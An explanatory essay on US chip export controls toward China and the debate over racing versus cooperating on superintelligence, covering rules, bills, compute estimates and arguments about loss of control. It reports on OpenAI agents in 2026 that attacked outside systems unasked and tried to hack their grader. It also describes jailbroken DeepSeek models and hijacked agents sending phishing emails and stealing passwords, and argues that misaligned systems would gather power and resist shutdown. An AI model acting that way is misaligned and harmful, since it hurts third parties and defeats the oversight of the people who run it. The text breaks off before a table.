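# Chip export controls in the debate over racing or cooperating with China on AI

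## What the controls restrict and how the positions divide

Chip export controls are US and allied rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory they use, and the equipment that makes both. The first rules date from October 2022, and American officials have revised them almost every year since. They interest people who study AI safety because computing power (compute) is a main ingredient of modern AI and by far the easiest one for a government to count and withhold. Chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories, while algorithms can spread over the internet. Most developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, are in the United States and China. Supporters of the controls say they give the American side a lead that it can use to be more cautious. Opponents say they provoke a race and rule out agreement, and others value them mostly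 as something to trade in negotiations.

### The chips and the companies behind them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and each later use runs a query through the same numbers. Both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw video games, suits this work far better than an ordinary processor because it does thousands of small calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly.

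An AI chip's performance depends on more than how fast it does arithmetic. A fast chip sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. The largest models also need many thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. American regulators have at different times targeted arithmetic speed, memory and these links.

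Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines they require. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips that developers buy but owns no factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

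That concentration is why the United States can restrict the trade. Nvidia is an American company and needs an American licence. For foreign firms, the US government relies on its "foreign direct product rule", which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own controls on chipmaking machines, though these are looser than many in Congress would like.

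Huawei's Ascend chips are a domestic alternative to Nvidia's in China. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary critical of chip sales, puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 805,000 chips, well short of Chinese demand. According to Huawei's published plans, it won't have a chip that matches Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024, until the last quarter of 2027. Of the 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 that the commentary covers, 100 were trained on American hardware.

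### From the first rules to the remote-access rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same computing performance for AI work, and sold them legally to Chinese customers.

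In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on links between chips and began limiting "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A second limit, on performance per unit of chip area, stopped buyers from getting round the first with many small chips. This ended sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory itself, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist.

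The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and put controls on the weights of some AI models. Industry and several allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

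Meanwhile, policy towards China itself went back and forth. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, then reversed that decision. In December 2025 it went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The United States takes 25 per cent on those sales through a tariff, according to Chatham House's expert comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Blackwell, the generation after the H200, remained off limits. The H200 permission has mattered less than seemed likely. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, states that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China in its latest quarter.

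Chinese developers have had two other routes to American chips. One is smuggling, which brought tens to hundreds of thousands of chips into China in 2024, according to estimates that AI Frontiers cites. The other is renting restricted chips remotely in data centres outside China. Renting was legal because the chips never entered China, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba did it on a large scale in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

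In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict chip rentals. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep foreign data centres from becoming a way round the existing limits. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, while the rest of the debate uses "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.) Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

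The rule took effect on 19 November, and it attaches to the hardware and not to the rental contract. Morrison Foerster set out how it works:

- An exporter needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across any data centres that operate as a linked whole.
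- Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, with an exception for qualifying American companies.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

An H200 scores roughly 15,800 on the bureau's measure, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers a good deal of ordinary commercial renting. The rule could still change, because the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Enforcement depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries must now identify their end users, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration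 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

### The bills in Congress

A later administration could undo a Commerce Department rule as easily as the current one undid the Diffusion Rule. Four bills would put restrictions into statute, but none was law as of 5 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict remote access | Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defence bill |
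| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad | Same |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from firms such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give allies 150 days to align their own rules | Same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend the Commerce Department's legal authority to the renting of restricted chips | The House has passed it; the Senate has not |

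Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures inside it rarely fail for lack of time. Lawmakers moved to attach the first three bills to it in July 2026 (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

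In November a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to the diversion of chips to China and strengthened the bills' prospects. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, judged that it had allowed a bipartisan consensus for tighter controls to re-emerge, with the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, in favour and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, apparently so. The last holdout was Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed Politico's report of 3 December that Scott had signalled support for the first time. The text of the combined bill was due within days. The leaders' agreement is a strong sign but does not guarantee passage, since a year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's help,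 had lobbied a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence bill.

### How far ahead the United States is

In this debate, a lead is the number of months by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's. There is no agreed way to measure it, and estimates depend on the models compared.

China has been ahead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that most of the strongest of these models were Chinese, and that Alibaba's Qwen family had overtaken Meta's Llama that September as the world's most popular.

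Closed models are harder to compare because, according to the same commentary, the leading developers typically withhold their most powerful and hazardous models until they have guardrails in place. A comparison of public releases can therefore miss part of the lead.

On Huawei's own schedule, Chinese chipmakers are more than three years behind Nvidia. Chinese models are more competitive than that delay would suggest, partly because Chinese developers have bought, rented or smuggled American chips. Chatham House gives cheaper methods of training and running models as another reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

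### Deny, sell, trade, or refuse the race

In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy (2024) drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts to sort views on American AI exports into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. The paper is mostly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Winter-Levy called the groupings crude, but they also fit the debate over China fairly well. In 2024, however, even many supporters of diffusion accepted some limits on selling hardware to China, so the question there has been how much to sell and on what terms.

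The first two camps often differ in their guesses about timing. People who favour control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a brief delay to a rival very important. People who favour diffusion more often expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so they see little benefit in a short delay.

**Denying China the chips** is now the position of leading members of both parties in Congress. Scott opened the Banking Committee's 3 December hearing by saying that the AI race would have a winner and that the door to chips for China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three bills in the defence package. MacCarthy reports that Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, wants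 a complete ban on advanced chip sales, and that Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wants to end renting too. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, also supports denial. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Some safety researchers support denial mainly because they expect fewer competitors at the frontier to leave more room for testing and safeguards, and national rivalry has little to do with their reasoning.

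Nvidia is the obvious advocate of selling the chips widely. In written testimony to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, but that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else. Inside the White House, Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks argued for wide sales in 2025 on the basis of market share, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this policy. The administration has since issued the remote-access rule, despite Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported reservations, so this camp no longer represents the whole government. MacCarthy supports a similar policy for a different reason, arguing that the Chinese government does not want to depend on American chips anyway and that the controls only speed up its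 drive to replace them.

Some people would **use the chips as leverage**, because they see them as most valuable for what China will give to get them. Winter-Levy's examples from the AI safety world are Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who proposed making access to American compute conditional on security measures and the reporting of AI incidents. Others would ask for concessions on trade or diplomacy. President Trump has not set out a doctrine, but approving H200 sales for a fee during a trade truce with China looks more like bargaining than like either denial or open selling. Democrats have been uneasy about this. When Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, senators including Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press him over those dealings, according to Roll Call's *AI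 export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

**Refuse the race.** Winter-Levy's three strategies all assume the United States should use its position in AI to get ahead of China, or at least to get its way. A fourth group disputes that. Some of its members think no one can safely win a race to superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed it. Others, including MacCarthy, accept that the two countries compete but want them to work together on shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. People who want less racing disagree about the chip controls. MacCarthy would relax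 them, while Warren, who told the same hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", would tighten them.

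## Whether it matters for safety which country builds superintelligence first

The safety case for holding China back assumes that the world would be safer if an American developer reached superintelligence before a Chinese one. This assumption combines three claims. The first is that whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The second is that the world would be worse off if the Chinese government held that advantage than if the American government did. The third is that a Chinese developer would be more careless about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. People often treat these as a single claim, but someone could easily believe one and doubt the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

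Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) and Amodei's essays make the fullest case for all three. The company wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly through tighter chip controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its evidence but doesn't make its arguments wrong.

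### Whether the first builder could dominate everyone else

Amodei's argument starts from the idea of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he described in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, as a new country of ten million people, all at Nobel Prize level in every field. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a month earlier, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. Because AI systems can help build better ones, Amodei thought a temporary lead might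 become a lasting one.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, questions whether nuclear weapons would stop China or the United States from dominating the other with powerful AI. Such AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei argues that other defences, such as counter-drones and better cybersecurity, would work only for a country whose own AI was about as strong.

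The feedback loop, at least, has now been reported as well as predicted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors.

But even a very fast loop might not lead to domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies might copy the leader's advances before the leader gained much from them, a point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had made in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). And a brilliant weapon design still has to be procured and produced. Rendall and colleagues don't claim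 that these points settle the matter. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei's argument has a more basic gap because it never specifies what the leader would be leading in. One country could have the best model on a mathematics benchmark while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, engineers, supply chains and trained units as well as good software. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it is a "material capability difference", large and lasting enough to change what one side can do to the other.

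Anthropic does have one example that meets this standard. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. That would have been a dangerous advantage, but far short of dominating all rivals, because it would have covered one field and lasted only until American developers had a similar model and defenders had patched the holes.

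Anthropic's paper also makes a weaker claim than Amodei's essays do. It rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It describes a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad and political stability, and it allows that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by putting them to use faster. This is easier to believe than a sudden and permanent victory, but it gives less support to the idea that everything depends on who is first.

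Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the prospect of a decisive advantage, which motivates the race to superintelligence, also makes racing self-defeating. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world has a strong reason to attack if it is about to lose. Rushing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of the system. If the winner does keep control, its own leaders will hold more power than any democracy's checks were built to contain.

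### What a Chinese government would do with it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power, because only China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. A government with enough capable AI would need far fewer people. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed, and to China's export of the same tools to other autocracies.

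This is good evidence of how the Chinese government treats people it already rules. Whether it would try to rule others is a separate question, and critics think Amodei conflates the two. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls the argument "strange" because Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

One reply is that China's past restraint is a poor guide, since it has never had an easy way to conquer the world. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* disputes the idea that the party seeks world domination. In the discussion of the essay, one participant holds that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would "obviously" take over if it could do so easily, safely and with almost no sacrifice. But as becomes clear in the same exchange, this argument rests on human nature and the nature of governments.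 If it is right, it applies to anyone with such a monopoly, including the United States.

Many opponents of racing worry about American power. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States. They also doubt that the Trump administration, which talks of "global AI dominance", would prioritize a safety regime. Amodei accepts part of this worry. He puts democracies that lead in AI second on his list of threats and AI companies fourth, and he admits that listing AI companies is awkward for the head of one. He argues that democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials who would refuse to turn against the public, but that a government could bypass these people with AI tools that need few operators. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda and put strict safeguards on autonomous weapons. He would still arm democracies,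 because he sees no other way to stop the autocracies.

Amodei needs to compare two dangerous outcomes, one in which the United States builds superintelligence first and one in which China does. It is reasonable to think that courts, elections and a free press make the American outcome less bad. How much less depends on whether those institutions would survive the technology, and Amodei says that some of the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

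An American lead would also do little for people in China, who Amodei says have the most to fear. Anthropic says the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and Amodei warns that an autocracy with powerful AI could become very hard to overthrow even if it never dominated anyone else. Second-best models may be good enough for that. Tighter chip controls could limit how much surveillance the government can run, but that is a separate benefit from the US building superintelligence first.

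All of this assumes that China might build superintelligence first, and some critics doubt that it is trying to. Rendall and colleagues see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public signs that Beijing is determined to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example of this promotion. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War".

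Anthropic reads Chinese intentions differently, citing the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Both readings can be right, since a country can spend heavily on AI to modernise its economy and military without aiming at superintelligence. Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are only "several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, so a long American pause could give China the lead whatever Beijing intends. That matters most to people who want the United States to slow down, and it is why Amodei would let American companies slow only as far as their lead allows.

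### How careful Chinese developers are

Of the three claims, the one about carelessness is the easiest to test. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese AI labs had published any safety evaluation results. None had published results on whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These figures count only publications, so they don't distinguish labs that keep their test results private from labs that never test.

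The most widely cited direct comparison is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked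 agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

These results call for some caution because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced them as proof that "American AI dominates". But independent work has reached similar conclusions. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research group FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but its safeguards failed almost completely against simple attacks. Anthropic cites another independent assessment, from April, in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused weapons-related requests far less often than American frontier models did.

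Weak safeguards are also more dangerous in open-weight models, which Chinese labs often release. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it.

Meanwhile, Chinese institutions have been paying more attention to the most serious risks:

- In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them very similar to those that companies from several countries had made at that year's AI summit in Seoul, including promises to look for severe dangers in their models and to be open about what the models can do.
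- By June 2025 China had its own counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a "pivotal moment", though one that faced substantial obstacles at home.
- Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published evaluations alongside it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*
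- In November 2025 a think tank under the industry ministry published a 58-page safety report, which included its first full set of security test results for coding models.

AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of Chinese commitments. Chinese political leaders were also less engaged with AI safety than the experts were. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that the official summaries of the main sessions at China's World Internet Conference in late 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Overall, the evidence suggests that Chinese developers have done less than American ones to prevent misuse.

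The 94 per cent figure comes from a jailbreak test, which measures whether a user can get a model to do something harmful that its developer has forbidden. It does not measure the risk of loss of control, in which a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. A lab that neglects safeguards against jailbreaks may well neglect loss of control too, but the figure is not evidence that it does. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier AI while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

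The most alarming known incident of this kind happened at an American company. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents are hard to reconcile with his warning in the same essay, which Bauschard quotes, that projects tied to the Chinese government would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

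There is little evidence on whether American or Chinese labs are better at keeping control of their systems. The incidents don't show that American labs are more careless. American companies have the most capable models and therefore the most opportunity for such incidents, and outside investigators examined the OpenAI case and published their findings. A similar failure in a Chinese lab might never become public.

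### What changes if nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the builder's nationality hardly matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its makers. Rendall and colleagues, who are less certain of the outcome, explain why an uncontrolled system might be so dangerous, and their reasoning applies in any country. Training rewards a system for what it does, not for why it does it, so a system with different goals can behave as its developers want until its circumstances change. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resist being switched off.

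Amodei is more hopeful and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, it matters both who builds the system and how fast they build it.

How much it matters who wins depends on how likely the builder is to lose control. In an example with invented numbers, a loss of control scores 0, a controlled superintelligence in American hands 100 and one in Chinese hands 40. If either builder would have a 95 per cent chance of losing control, an American victory scores 5 on average and a Chinese one 2, so it makes little difference who wins. If the chance is 5 per cent for both, the averages are 95 and 38, and the winner matters a great deal.

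If the United States could guarantee winning by rushing, but rushing raised its chance of losing control to 30 per cent, rushing would be worth 70. If it instead took its time, kept the risk at 5 per cent and had an even chance of coming first, the average would be 66.5, so rushing would be slightly better. But anyone who scores a controlled Chinese superintelligence at 70 instead of 40 gets about 81 for taking time, which makes rushing much the worse choice. People who agree about the technical danger can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

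Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. If the rival's victory is scored low enough, the calculation will justify almost any risk.

If an American company builds superintelligence carefully and a Chinese one builds it carelessly a year later, the first company's care may not protect anyone. Being first solves this only if the leader can then stop the others or persuade them to be careful, and stopping them would require something close to a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use its lead to set up an international safety regime on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues reply that the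 United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Anthropic expects an American lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate. But if there is no finish line to the race, as the company also believes, other developers will keep reaching the frontier, and each will have to keep control of its own systems.

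*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Both camps support sharing alignment research with rivals. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Copying would narrow the difference between a careful developer and a careless one without anyone having to win the race first. But using the methods takes time and computing power, which a developer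 that fears being overtaken may decide it can't spare.

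## How a chip advantage could buy time for safety work

Chip controls could ease the fear of being overtaken. The argument is that with fewer chips, Chinese developers would have less compute, and their best models would fall further behind. American developers could then slow down on purpose, which people in the field call pacing, and use the extra time to make their systems safer. Anthropic describes the alternative as a neck-and-neck race in which companies in both countries release models without prudent testing and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

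Each step in this argument depends on the one before it. The evidence is good for the first step, the gap in chips, but weaker for the later steps.

### From fewer chips to a compute gap

Huawei's output is a rough guide to what China could make for itself if no American chips got through. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The same figures appear in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). They are based on Huawei making 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice McGuire's median case. In the median case, Huawei's output of computing power is under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

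Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and money going into AI, has a newer estimate close to McGuire's. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, with each Huawei chip rated at roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Huawei's total output of computing power would then be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

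The gap in compute that Chinese developers can use is much smaller, because most of their compute comes from foreign chips. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), ChinaTalk added up every source it could find, counting in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic.

| Where China's compute comes from | H100-equivalents (median estimate) |
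|---|---|
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, though ChinaTalk gives a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for it, 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

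On ChinaTalk's numbers, everyone else had about six times as much compute as China, and the ratio would have been about ten if Chinese companies had lost their rented chips. The effect of rented chips helps to explain why published estimates of the compute gap differ. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of capacity and China 12 per cent, a little over six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, uses nine to one. The highest of these figures, 11 to one, comes from a study that Anthropic cites and is a forecast of the gap if the United States tightened its restrictions.

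The gap also depends on Washington restricting legal chip sales to China. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* relays similar calculations by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with large legal sales of advanced chips.

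### Why a tenfold gap has meant a lead of only months

A gap in compute translates into a rough lead in time. McGuire reports that the compute behind a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American lab's compute and both labs' compute grows at that pace, the Chinese lab will be able to match today's American training run in about 19 months. Alexander similarly estimates that a tenfold gap gives a lead of one to two years. At McGuire's growth rate, the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would require a gap of roughly 4 to 18 times, so an elevenfold gap should be enough.

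The actual lead looks much shorter, and Anthropic estimates it at several months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would correspond to a gap of about two to one, not ten to one.

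This is partly because national totals exaggerate the gap between individual labs. RAND notes that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. By the same arithmetic, that would give a lead of ten or eleven months. China could narrow the gap further by pooling its chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing will build very large clusters so that at least one Chinese lab gets close to parity.

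Chinese labs also copy through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

Chinese labs have trained frontier models on smuggled and rented chips. Anthropic, citing American officials and press reports, says DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Citing the Financial Times, it says Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on rented ones.

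Finally, researchers publish papers and read each other's, and Alexander thinks most advances made in one country spread quickly to the other or get stolen.

Chip controls can limit smuggling and renting, but they cannot stop researchers from reading published papers, and they affect distillation only indirectly. Anthropic argues that a lab still needs a certain amount of compute to distil well, so restricting compute further would also hinder copying. But if copying explains most of why Chinese models are close to American ones, tighter controls will widen the lead by less than the difference in compute would imply.

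Still, there is decent evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese companies. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge".

Compute may also matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI systems doing research will speed up this process. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage might make research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. An American lab with that advantage would steadily extend its lead, provided nobody copied its work. But Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or algorithms, and frontier labs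 are not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state.

### How much slowing a lead allows

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues in his September 2026 essay on pacing that democracies can slow AI development by no more than American companies' lead over projects tied to the Chinese government. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead.

The table illustrates the rule with numbers. It assumes that Chinese developers work at a constant speed and that American developers either stop or work at half speed.

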